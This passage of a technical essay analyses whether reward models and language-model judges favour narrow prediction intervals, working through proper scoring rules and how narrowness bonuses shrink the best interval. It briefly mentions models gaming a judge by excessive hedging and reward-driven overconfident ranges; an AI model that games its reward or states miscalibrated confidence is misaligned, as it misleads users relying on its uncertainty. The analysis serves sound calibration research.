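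Current models still usually give wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers and assertive language in only 2.1%. One would expect this style from rewards that favour plain statements over both hedges and emphasis, but models could also have learned it from ordinary text.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models directly as judges, in place of human raters or a separate reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them by adding hedges and emphatic phrases to answers without changing their content. The judges were given the reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of correct answers fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when they were hedged, and a small Llama model's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo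 was an exception in this test, but it also penalized hedges when choosing between two answers. Most of the judges ranked plain wording first, emphatic wording second and hedged wording last, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found.

Having the reference answer almost entirely prevented the bias in human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, but most of these models were still biased when they had it.

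Results from 2024 may not describe current judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the best-known bias, which favours answers based on their position in the list, had almost disappeared from 2026 language-model judges, but all five that it tested still had a bias related to length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that confident wording could still sway judges, to a degree that depended on their instructions. Making one answer more assertive shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary judging prompt, 8 to 14 under another, and at most 2 under the most resistant one.

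### Does a dislike of hedges imply a liking for narrow ranges?

All of these studies changed words or a confidence score rather than the width of a numerical range, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to numerical ranges.

Gaertig and Simmons found that people rate advisers lower for saying "not sure" but generally not for giving a range. Fein and colleagues tested a phrase very close to "not sure". A reward model could accurately learn that people dislike this wording and still give scores that don't depend on the width of an interval.

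The confidence scores in Leng and colleagues' experiments are closer to intervals because they are numbers, but they correspond to an interval's stated confidence level rather than its width. If 90 to 110 megawatts is an honest 68% interval for the electricity grid, a reward for high stated confidence would encourage a model to call the same range a 90% interval. That would be just as misleading as narrowing the range, but a developer can prevent it by specifying the confidence level in the question. The model could then gain only by changing the width, which these experiments did not test.

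Some evidence suggests that reward models can favour vague answers instead. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to replace a few specific claims with many general ones. Reward models and language-model judges often favoured these vaguer versions, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A wide range is also harder to prove false, but the vague answers covered more topics as well, which a wide range does not.

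Hedging can also raise the reward if the reward comes from checking each claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging so that models can't use it to game the judge. Each hedge beyond an allowed number cuts the reward by about 10%. A judge that looks mainly for errors could likewise encourage prediction intervals that are too wide.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which unnecessary precision came across as pedantic or socially inappropriate. Together with the low scores for emphatic phrases, this suggests that any reward for narrowing a range might stop, or become a penalty, before the range shrinks to a single number.

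A reward model can learn about interval width from preference data only if raters compare answers that differ in width. If such pairs are rare, its scores for different widths will depend on what it learned about other features, and could favour either narrow or wide intervals. Current reward models may favour narrow intervals, given how people read narrow ranges, but the evidence on hedging doesn't establish that they do.

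### The missing experiment

No published study appears to change only the width of a stated range and record how reward models or language-model judges score it. In related work, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges with assertive wrong answers and hedged correct ones, and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts intervals around a judge's own scores. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes a system called BAGEN that rewards narrow ranges containing the true cost of a task, but its designers wrote the preference for narrow ranges into the reward.

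The experiment would be simple to run on existing reward models. One set of questions would contain all the information needed to calculate the correct range, such as "Peak demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 10. Give a 90% interval for tomorrow." The answers would be identical apart from the range: 99 to 101, 95 to 105, 90 to 110, 84 to 116 or 60 to 140. Using only whole numbers would keep some ranges from looking more precise because of their decimal places. A reward model that scored the answers accurately would give its highest score to 84 to 116. If 90 to 110 scored highest, that would suggest a preference for narrowness, and the difference between the two scores would measure that preference in the same units as the training reward.

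A second set would ask for real forecasts and obscure facts without supplying the distribution. The reward model would then have less to judge by besides the answer's appearance, as raters often do, so any effect of interval width on its scores should be easier to see. Both sets would also need a version that reveals the outcome. If demand turned out to be 112 megawatts, only the two widest ranges would contain it, and a reward model that still favoured 95 to 105 would be rewarding narrowness despite a visible miss.

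People should judge the same answers, side by side and one at a time, with every range labelled 90%. If people and reward models both favoured ranges that were too narrow, the bias probably came from the raters, and collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't fix it. If only the reward models favoured them, developers could correct the models with examples in which the narrower range loses. If only people did, current reward models might be safe, but could acquire the bias once developers collected more comparisons between ranges.

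## Which scores make the true quantiles the best report?

When a developer rewards a model by comparing its 90% range with a recorded outcome, the reward has to make reporting the model's own 5% and 95% quantiles its best answer. Several formulas do this, most of them built on a simple penalty for a single quantile. Statisticians usually write these scores so that lower is better, so a developer would negate them to get a reward.

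### Pinball loss

Suppose the forecaster for the town's grid has to state only her 95% quantile. Pinball loss charges her 0.95 points for every megawatt by which demand exceeds her number, and 0.05 points for every megawatt by which it falls short. For a quantile at level τ, a report q and an outcome y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

To find the best report, imagine raising q by a tiny amount d, and let F(q) be the probability she gives to outcomes below q. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, and the loss falls by τd. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. The expected change is therefore

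F(q)(1 − τ)d − (1 − F(q))τd = (F(q) − τ)d.

Raising q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) equals τ, which is the definition of the quantile. At 110 megawatts, for example, 84% of her probability lies below her report, so each extra megawatt lowers her expected loss by about 0.11 points. At 120 megawatts, 98% lies below, and each extra megawatt adds about 0.03. Her expected loss is lowest at 116.4 megawatts. The argument holds whatever the shape of her belief, including lopsided ones.

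### The interval score

A central 90% interval is a pair of quantiles, so a developer can score it by adding the pinball loss of the lower end at 5% to that of the upper end at 95%. If the outcome lies inside the range, the sum comes to 0.05 times the width. If the outcome lies outside, the distance of the miss is added on top. Dividing by 0.05, or by α/2 in general, gives the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range),

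where l and u are the ends of the range. Because dividing by a constant doesn't change which report is best, the true quantiles remain the best report. Statisticians use the two forms interchangeably. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, for instance, average the two pinball losses to choose between candidate sets of prediction intervals with similar coverage.

The factor 2/α determines how much probability the best interval leaves outside. For a 90% interval, the factor is 20. Raising the upper end by one megawatt always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 points whenever demand lies above it. This reduces the average penalty as long as demand lies above the upper end more than one time in 20, so the best upper end leaves exactly 5% of the probability above it. The same reasoning leaves 5% below the lower end. For a 95% interval, the factor is 40, which leaves 2.5% on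 each side.

If the forecaster's belief is normal with standard deviation σ, her honest range extends zσ either side of the mean, where z is 1.645 for a 90% range, so its width is 2zσ. Demand exceeds the upper end by σ(φ(z) − zα/2) on average, counting days when it doesn't as zero, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The two ends add an expected penalty of 4φ(z)σ/α − 2zσ. The −2zσ cancels the width, so the expected score is 4φ(z)σ/α, or about 4.13σ at 90%. An honest forecaster can therefore lower her expected score only by learning more, which reduces σ.

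For the grid, with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, the expected scores at 90% are:

| Stated range | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 140 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| 83.6 to 116.4 | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41.3 |
| 90 to 110 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| 95 to 105 | 10.0 | 79.1 | 89.1 |
| 99 to 101 | 2.0 | 140.4 | 142.4 |

The score heavily penalizes ranges that are much too narrow. A range of 95 to 105 scores worse than one of 60 to 140, which is more than twice as wide as it should be. But making the honest range 10% narrower worsens the expected score by only about 0.6 points, although coverage falls to 86%. Even a modest width bonus can therefore move the best range.

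The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster can adjust each interval separately. Gneiting and Raftery studied a case where she can't, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs usually agreed with each other too closely. They multiplied all the spreads by the same factor. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at a factor of 2.11, but their average interval score was best at 1.72. At that factor, the intervals were 18% narrower and missed more than 10% of the time.

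This happens because a common factor widens wide intervals by more millibars than narrow ones. At the best factor, the share of misses is 10% only when each miss is weighted by its interval's width. Misses by very narrow intervals hardly count, and they were more common here. A language model's coverage could similarly settle below 90%, even without a width bonus, if training mostly rescaled its ranges without improving how well it distinguishes hard questions from easy ones.

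### Scoring the United Nations estimates

We can also apply the interval score to the two United Nations estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The true number was 159, so the narrow range missed by 9. As 90% intervals, the narrow range scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide range scores its width, 250. Most participants in Yaniv and Foster's study preferred the narrow range, which also has the better (lower) score under this proper scoring rule.

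If both ranges are 95% intervals, the narrow one scores 10 + 40 × 9 = 370 and the wide one still scores 250, so the order reverses. The two would tie at a level of 92.5%. The estimates of US education spending, in billions of dollars, give a different result:

| Range | Distance of miss | Score at 50% | Score at 90% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members, 140 to 150 | 9 | 46 | 190 | 370 |
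| UN members, 50 to 300 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Education, 18 to 20 | 2.5 | 12 | 52 | 102 |
| Education, 20 to 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The majority's choice of 18 to 20 billion gets the better interval score only if the ranges' coverage level is below about 72%. The estimates had no stated level, so neither choice can show that people judged badly.

On a single question, even a proper score can easily favour a range that missed over one that didn't, so a rater's preference for one narrow range that missed is weak evidence of a harmful bias. To show that raters reward narrowness too much, a researcher would have to find that, over many pairs of ranges with a stated confidence level, the ranges raters chose scored worse on average than the ones they rejected.

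### Other proper scores for the same interval

The interval score is one member of a large family. According to Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, essentially every strictly proper score for the central interval has the form

w₁(1[y ≤ l] − α/2)(g₁(l) − g₁(y)) + w₂(1[y ≤ u] − (1 − α/2))(g₂(u) − g₂(y)),

apart from rescaling and terms that the report can't affect. Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, w₁ and w₂ are positive weights, and g₁ and g₂ are increasing functions. Setting both functions to g(x) = x and both weights to 2/α gives the interval score.

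The functions can vary because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the values on it. For example, the 5% quantile of the logarithm of demand is the logarithm of the 5% quantile of demand. If a developer uses logarithms for g, the score depends on ratios, and a range of 50 to 100 is penalized as much for its width as one of 500 to 1,000. On that scale, the narrow United Nations estimate still has the better (lower) score at 90%, 1.23 against 1.79, and the worse one at 95%, 2.40 against 1.79.

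Brehmer and Gneiting also proved that g₁ and g₂ must be straight lines if the score stays the same whenever the range and the outcome shift by the same amount. They must also be straight lines if the score is differentiable and multiplying every number by a constant multiplies the score by that constant. If misses above and below must also count equally, only the interval score meets the requirements.

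Those properties suit a developer whose questions all concern similar quantities. With mixed questions, the plain interval score gives the most weight to those with the largest numbers, so a question about a country's population can outweigh one about a person's age. This weighting can be reasonable. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The weighting is harder to defend when the numbers are large only because of the unit.

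Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that giving up properness can be worthwhile in exercises that teach people to make better predictions, where the score also has to feel intuitive. A language model doesn't need an intuitive score, so this is a weak reason to give up properness when training one.

### Intervals that no score can elicit

Statisticians call something elicitable if there is a score for which the correct reports, and no others, have the best expected value. The central interval is elicitable, but no such score exists for a request for "any interval with 90% coverage".

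Suppose demand on the grid depends on whether a factory opens tomorrow, and the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it will. The middle columns show what she would believe about demand if she knew whether the factory would open.

| Demand in megawatts | Factory shut | Factory open | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 90 | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| 90 to 105 | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| 105 to 110 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
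| Anything else | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Coverage of 90 to 110 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of 85 to 105 | 95% | 85% | 90% |

If she knows what the factory will do, 90 to 110 is a correct answer and 85 to 105 is not, so a suitable score must give 90 to 110 the better expected value in both cases. If she doesn't know, her expected score for any range is the average of its expected scores in the two cases, so 90 to 110 must still have the better expected score. But both ranges now have exactly 90% coverage, so their expected scores should be equal, and no formula can meet both requirements.

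Averaging two beliefs also averages each report's expected score. So if some report is correct under both beliefs, the correct reports for the mixture must be exactly those that are correct under both. Mathematicians call this a convex-level-set property, and anything that violates it can't be elicited. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) show that a score can elicit the complete collection of ranges with at least 90% coverage. They also prove that, as a result, no score can elicit just one freely chosen range from that collection.

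Asking for the shortest 90% interval removes the free choice but causes a different problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance, spread evenly, that a power cut will end within the first hour, and a 10% chance that it will end between hours two and five. Her shortest 90% interval is zero to one hour. A second forecaster spreads the same 90% evenly over the first two hours, so her shortest interval is zero to two hours. If the first forecaster now gives a 0.1% chance to the second one's view, the first hour holds only 89.955% of her probability, and she needs the whole second hour to reach 90%. The correct interval has doubled in length, but the expected scores have hardly changed, so if the one-hour interval clearly had the better expected score before, it still does.

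Brehmer and Gneiting extended this result to many kinds of belief. They left open whether a suitable score exists when every possible value has some probability density, as with mixtures of normal curves. The question doesn't matter for symmetric beliefs with a single peak, because the shortest interval and the central interval are the same.

When beliefs are lopsided, the wording of the question can conflict with the reward. Suppose a repair takes 10 days on average and its length follows an exponential distribution. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23 days and has an expected interval score of 43.0. The central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 days and has an expected score of 39.7, which is better because lower scores are better. A model asked for "the narrowest range you are 90% sure of" but graded on the interval score would therefore score better by giving the central interval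 instead. A developer can avoid this conflict by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

If the developer instead fixes the width and asks for the range of that width most likely to contain the outcome, the score can simply give one point for a hit and none for a miss. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only proper score for the task. The fixed width prevents the model from gaining by narrowing its range, but also from showing how uncertain it is.

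When the outcome is a small whole number, several intervals can share the best expected score. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a count equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. As 80% intervals, the ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected interval score of 3, though their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. A model that predicts small counts can therefore report correct quantiles and still have coverage above the nominal level.

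### Scoring more of the distribution

A model that states only a 90% interval leaves out what it believes about values within the range. The weighted interval score covers more of the distribution by combining a median m with K intervals at different levels:

(½|y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × the interval score at αₖ) / (K + ½).

Each weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the interval score, so a miss of one unit adds the same penalty at every level. The formula equals twice the average pinball loss over all the stated quantiles, so it is also proper. Suppose the grid forecaster states a median of 100, a 50% interval of 93.3 to 106.7 and her usual 90% interval, and demand is 112. The median contributes 6.0, the 50% interval 8.6 and the 90% interval 1.6, and dividing their sum by 2.5 gives 6.5.

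Bracher and colleagues proposed this score for COVID-19 forecasts, with 11 intervals and a median. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same levels and weights. The score would be just as proper with other weights. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that the usual weights approximate an older score and don't reflect any particular public health decision.

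That older score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which grades a whole distribution. For every possible threshold x, the forecaster's distribution gives a probability F(x) that the outcome will be no higher than x. The CRPS takes the squared difference between F(x) and the result (1 if the outcome was no higher than x, 0 if it was higher) and adds up these squares over all thresholds. If she believes the probability at some threshold is p and reports s, her expected squared difference is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when s equals p. Since this holds at every threshold, she minimizes her expected total by reporting the distribution she believes.

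Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent form that needs only random draws from the forecast:

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for an average and X and X′ are independent draws. A developer could estimate this by asking a language model the same question many times. The first term measures how far the answers are from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the differences between them. Without the second term, the model's best strategy would be to give its median every time.

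The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast assigned to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes the density is p but states s. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, her expected value of ln(s/p) is at most her expected value of s/p − 1, which is never above zero. Stating s instead of p therefore can't improve her expected score, so the log score is proper.

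You can't calculate a log score from a range alone, because a range doesn't specify a density. Bracher and colleagues note that even 23 quantiles aren't always enough, since the analyst has to guess the shape of the tail when the outcome falls beyond the most extreme quantile. The log score also gives an infinite penalty when the forecast assigned zero density to the outcome. One flu forecasting contest capped the penalty at 10 to avoid this, but the cap made the score improper.

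The log score can also reward extreme forecasts when outcomes are whole or rounded numbers. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which it encouraged forecasters to place tall, thin spikes of density on the values that could occur. Removing the logarithm and using the density itself as the score doesn't help. For their air pressure forecasts, the best common factor under that score was 0.05, which amounts to claiming near certainty. The best factor was 2.41 under the log score and 1.62 under the CRPS.

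### How the scores treat overconfidence

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The United Nations estimates are an example. If each range is the central 90% of a normal curve, the narrow estimate has the better CRPS, 12.3 against 19.1 (lower is better), and also the better interval score. The wide estimate has the better log score, 5.3 against 12.6. The CRPS rewards the narrow estimate for being close to 159, whereas the log score depends only on the density at 159, which was almost zero for the narrow estimate.

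Bracher and colleagues found the same contrast among 26 models that forecast the 2016/2017 US flu season. Two had roughly the right central values but distributions that were too narrow. They did fairly well on the CRPS and the weighted interval score but exceptionally badly on the log score.

The last two columns of the table show the penalty for misstating uncertainty when the true belief is normal and the forecaster gets the centre right. The CRPS penalises halving the standard deviation about half as much as doubling it, while the log score penalises halving more than twice as much as doubling. The 90% interval score penalises the two errors almost equally. The log score's figures are in points because changing units shifts its zero, which would make percentages meaningless.

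| Score | What the model states | Largest penalty | Effect of changing units | Cost of halving the standard deviation | Cost of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, at 5% or 95% | One quantile | No limit; grows in proportion to the miss | Multiplies the score | 52% | 60% |
| Interval score, at 90% | Two quantiles | No limit; 20 points per unit of miss | Multiplies the score | 52% | 60% |
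| Weighted interval score, 11 intervals | Median and 22 other quantiles | No limit; at most 1 point per unit of miss | Multiplies the score | 11% | 18% |
| CRPS | A whole distribution, or many draws from it | No limit; at most 1 point per unit of miss | Multiplies the score | 8% | 16% |
| Log score | A density, or a probability for each outcome | Infinite, even for a near miss | Adds the same constant to every forecast's score | 0.81 points | 0.32 points |

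## How far does a reward for narrowness shrink the best interval?

When a reward model adds a bonus for narrowness to a proper score, the best interval gets narrower by an amount that depends on both the score's formula and the size of the bonus. If the forecaster's belief is normal with standard deviation σ, a few lines of calculus are usually enough to find the new best interval. The figures below are derived this way unless a source is named.

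Because a normal belief is symmetric, the best interval under all these rewards is centred on the mean. It extends k standard deviations to either side, so its width is 2kσ. An honest 90% interval has k = 1.645.

### Points for a hit, minus a charge for width

Some rewards, such as the hit-and-width rule, contain no proper score. This rule gives one point if the interval contains the true value and subtracts c points per unit of width. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025), the most prominent losses in the decision theory of confidence intervals have this form.

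Raising k by a tiny amount d adds 2φ(k)d to the chance of a hit, where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, and costs 2cσd points. The forecaster should therefore widen her range until

φ(k) = cσ.

The curve is never higher than 0.399. If cσ is larger than that, even the first sliver of width costs more than it earns, and her best answer is a single number. A charge of 0.1 points per unit of width gives these results:

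| σ | Best width | Coverage | Honest 90% width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 76% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 55% | 9.9 |
| 3.5 | 3.6 | 39% | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 13.2 |

The best interval is widest when σ is about 2.4, where k equals 1. At σ = 4, the forecaster who knows the least gives a single number, so a reader who judges by width would think she knows the most.

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied this behaviour for Student's t, which is used when the standard deviation must be estimated from the data. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call it Casella's paradox and work through a normal example where the only possible answers are the honest interval and a single point. The point scores better once σ exceeds (1 − α)/(2zc), where z is the honest k and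 c is the penalty on width. For a 90% interval with c = 0.1, this threshold is about 2.7.

One repair is to penalise width relative to σ. The condition for the best interval becomes φ(k) = c, which no longer involves σ, and a c of 0.103 gives 90% coverage to every forecaster with a normal belief. Kabaila's (2012) *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* proves that this change restores the usual confidence interval for a normal mean. But the grader of a language model doesn't know the model's σ, and a model that reported its own σ could reduce the penalty by overstating it. Kabaila doesn't recommend the repair for general use, and prefers to minimise average length among intervals whose coverage never falls below the target.

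Casella and his colleagues kept the reward for a hit but replaced the width w with a quantity that levels off as w grows, such as w/(w + s) for some constant s. A forecaster with a normal distribution then never does best with a single number, but her best interval covers at least 94% of the probability whatever s is, so no choice of s gives 90%. Askanazi and colleagues also discuss a rule by Schlag and van der Weele that multiplies instead of subtracting. In its simplest form, a hit earns 1 − w/R, where R is the full range of possible values, and a miss earns nothing. If demand on the grid must lie between 0 and 200 megawatts, the best interval covers 95% when σ is 10 and about 70% when σ is 40. Neither rule shrinks the best interval to a single number, but under both the coverage still depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. Askanazi and colleagues find the same problem in every rule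 that uses only the width and whether the interval hit.

Measuring coverage over many forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Askanazi and colleagues consider a loss equal to the average width plus a penalty that begins only when long-run coverage falls below the nominal level. Suppose half the questions have a σ of 10 megawatts and half have a σ of 50. If the penalty is high enough, the best strategy covers exactly 90% of outcomes overall, but 97.5% on the easy questions and 82.5% on the hard ones. Its intervals are 9% narrower on average than honest ones. The narrowest calibrated intervals in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation had the same flaw.

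### Dividing the error by the width

The rule that Yaniv and Foster fitted to people's preferences adds the error divided by the width g to a multiple of ln(g). Call the multiplier a, to keep it apart from the permitted share of misses. For a normal belief the average error is 0.80σ, so the expected loss is

0.80σ/g + a ln(g).

Widening the range by a tiny amount d lowers the first term by 0.80σd/g² and raises the second by ad/g. These changes are equal when g = 0.80σ/a, so the best width is proportional to the expected error, and an uncertain forecaster always states a wider range than a confident one. The best range can't shrink to a point, because the first term grows without limit as g approaches zero.

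The best range is very narrow, covering only 31% of the probability when the coefficient *a* is 1 and 41% at the reported value of 0.74. Isengildina and Mattos re-estimated the coefficient from their share-price experiment at 1.46, which would mean 22% coverage, but they measured preferences in dollars, so the two coefficients may not be comparable. For a 90% interval to be the best answer, *a* would have to be about 0.24. The formula doesn't include the nominal level, so a forecaster's best range would be the same whether the question asked for a 50% or a 99% interval.

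People's stated ranges are not far from this optimum. At 0.74, the median error would be 0.63 times the width. In the 1997 studies by Yaniv and Foster, the average person's median error was 0.70 times the width for conversational ranges, 0.71 for plus-or-minus ranges and 1.08 for 95% intervals. The match is rough, and people's errors don't follow a normal curve, but the results fit the idea that speakers give listeners about as much precision as listeners like.

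For a rater who doesn't yet know the outcome, only the a ln(g) term is left, and that term rewards narrowing without limit.

### Adding a width bonus to the interval score

Now suppose the reward does contain a proper score, the interval score, and a reward model adds λ points for every unit by which the range is shorter. Lengthening the upper end by one megawatt costs 1 + λ points instead of 1, and for a 90% interval it still saves 20 points whenever demand lies above that end. The best upper end therefore leaves (1 + λ)/20 of the probability above it. The lower end works the same way, and at a general level the total share of misses is

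α(1 + λ).

This holds for any continuous belief, including lopsided ones, until the two ends meet at the median. Only the change in width depends on the normal curve:

| λ | Coverage of a "90%" interval | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | none |
| 0.1 | 89% | −3% |
| 0.5 | 85% | −12% |
| 1 | 80% | −22% |
| 3 | 60% | −49% |
| 9 | 0% | −100% |

At λ = 1, the bonus for narrowness is as large as the score's own penalty for width, and the best interval misses twice as often. A 95% interval would then cover 90%, and a forecaster asked for a 90% interval would give her true 80% interval.

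Askanazi and colleagues state the general result behind this. If the score deducts p points for each unit the outcome falls below the interval and q points for each unit above it, the best endpoints are the quantiles at 1/p and 1 − 1/q. A width bonus has the same effect as dividing both penalties by 1 + λ, so a developer who knew λ could cancel the bonus by multiplying both penalties by 1 + λ. But nobody writes λ into a reward model, and it may differ from one kind of question to another.

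*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions. The intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the outcomes, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, covered 61.5%. A forecaster with correct beliefs would choose those levels of coverage if λ were about 1.1 and 2.9, respectively. A bonus for narrowness would have to be about that large to explain the whole gap by itself, but the models may have had no such bonus in their training, since mistaken beliefs produce the same shortfall.

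### Why small bonuses matter

The grid forecaster's 10% cut in width lowered coverage by about 4 points but worsened her expected score by only 1.5%. With a 20% cut, the score is 6% worse and coverage is 81%. With a 30% cut, the score is 16% worse and coverage is 75%.

The expected score has zero slope at the honest interval, so the damage from a small shortening grows with the square of the change. For a normal belief, shortening the interval by a fraction ε worsens the expected score by roughly ½z²ε² of its value, while coverage falls roughly in proportion to ε. It is therefore easy to lose coverage without noticing a change in the score.

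Chance makes the difference even harder to see. Suppose a developer scores the honest range and the 10% shorter one on the same outcomes. The shorter range scores slightly better on most questions, but on about one in eight it scores worse, usually by a much larger margin. The developer would need about 1,100 outcomes before the average difference exceeded twice its standard error.

### Why the size of the score matters

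The factor 2/α makes the interval score large compared with a bonus from elsewhere. The sum of the two pinball losses lacks that factor, so each extra unit at the upper end costs α/2 points, plus λ for the lost bonus, and saves one point whenever the outcome lies above it. The share of misses on each side is therefore

α/2 + λ.

At the 95% level, a λ of 0.05 raises the misses on each side from 2.5% to 7.5%, and coverage drops to 85%. Under the interval score, the same bonus raises them only to 2.625%, and coverage drops to 94.75%. The increase in misses is 40 times smaller under the interval score because 2/α is 40. At the 90% level, the factor is 20.

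This protection comes entirely from the score's scale. For a 95% interval, multiplying the summed pinball losses by 40 would give the same resistance, as would dividing the reward model's weight by 40. The scaled and unscaled versions therefore stop being interchangeable once a developer adds another reward.

Averaging the two pinball losses, as Azizi and colleagues do, makes the score even smaller and would double the effect of any bonus. The weighted interval score has a larger divisor. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasts, uses a median and intervals at 50%, 80% and 90%, so its divisor is 3.5. If a reward model added λ for each unit by which any interval was narrowed, the best interval would miss on each side with probability α/2 + 3.5λ. With λ at 0.05, the three intervals would cover 15%, 45% and 55%. The COVID-19 forecasts have 11 intervals and a divisor of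 11.5, so the same bonus would shrink all of them to the median.

The CRPS has no such factor either. Suppose the model states a normal distribution with the right mean and a standard deviation of s. Its expected CRPS is 0.798√(s² + σ²) − 0.564s. A bonus of λ for each unit of the 90% interval adds 3.29λs, and the best s then satisfies

s/√(s² + σ²) = 0.707 − 4.12λ.

Without a bonus, this gives s = σ. At λ = 0.05, the best s is 0.58σ. The table compares the scores at λ = 0.05.

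| Score | Coverage of a "90%" interval at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Interval score | 89.5% |
| Two pinball losses, added | 80% |
| Two pinball losses, averaged | 70% |
| CRPS, with a normal forecast | 66% |
| Weighted interval score, three intervals | 55% |

All these scores and the width are in the units of the outcome, so switching from megawatts to gigawatts doesn't change λ or the coverage.

### Bonuses for relative narrowness

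Raters may respond to ratios of widths, as Yaniv and Foster's rule assumes, instead of absolute widths. Suppose the bonus rises by κ points each time the natural logarithm of the width falls by one. If raters choose the narrower of two ranges 60% of the time when it is half as wide as the other, the usual formula for fitting reward models gives a κ of ln(1.5)/ln(2), or 0.58.

In theory, this bonus shrinks the best interval under the interval score to a single point at any κ above zero. Reporting a single number has a finite expected penalty of 16.0σ, while the bonus grows without limit as the width approaches zero. Askanazi and colleagues noted in a footnote that a version of their own loss using log width would similarly encourage forecasters to report intervals of zero length.

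In practice, a model can write only a limited number of decimal places. In the grid example, the standard deviation is 10 megawatts, and suppose the shortest range the model can state is 0.01 megawatts wide. As κ rises from zero, the best 90% interval shrinks gradually until its coverage is about 85%, then jumps to the shortest possible range when κ reaches about 15. A κ of 0.58 is far below that threshold and leaves coverage at 89.8%. But if the developer records demand in gigawatts, every interval score is a thousand times smaller and the threshold falls to 0.015, so a κ of 0.58 is enough to make the shortest possible range the best answer.

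The log score holds up better. For a normal density with the right mean and standard deviation s, the expected score plus the bonus is, apart from constants,

(1 + κ) ln(s) + σ²/(2s²).

The best s is σ/√(1 + κ). At κ = 0.58 it is 0.79σ, and the stated 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes. At κ = 1 it is 0.71σ, and the interval covers 76%. Neither σ nor the units affect the coverage. No bonus of this kind can make the best interval shrink to zero width, because the σ²/(2s²) term grows much faster than the logarithm as s shrinks.

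When the narrowness bonus is based on plain width, the best interval under the log score also never collapses, but how much it shrinks depends on the units. With λ at 0.05, the 90% interval covers 87% of outcomes when σ is 1, 74% when σ is 10 and 46% when σ is 100. Halving the spread loses the same number of points under the log score whatever its size, but earns a larger bonus when the range is wide.

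A penalty that grows without limit as the stated spread approaches zero prevents the collapse. Interval rules can have this property too, including one by Rice, Lumley and Szpiro that Askanazi and colleagues describe. It adds a penalty on the half-width h to the squared error divided by h. The best range is the mean plus or minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Doubling the width penalty divides the best width by √2, so for a normal belief a 90% interval would cover 76%, slightly less than the 80% under the interval score. Multiplying the width penalty by ten would still leave 40% coverage, while the same change reduces the interval score's best range to a point.

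Under these rules, the ends of the best interval are no longer fixed quantiles of the belief. The squared-error rule gives 90% coverage only if the belief has a suitable shape. The same is true if a developer treats an interval's ends as the 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal curve and applies the log score, because the best normal curve matches the mean and standard deviation of the belief. For a lopsided belief, such as one about how long a repair will take, either rule can put the lower end below zero.

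### What a cap takes away

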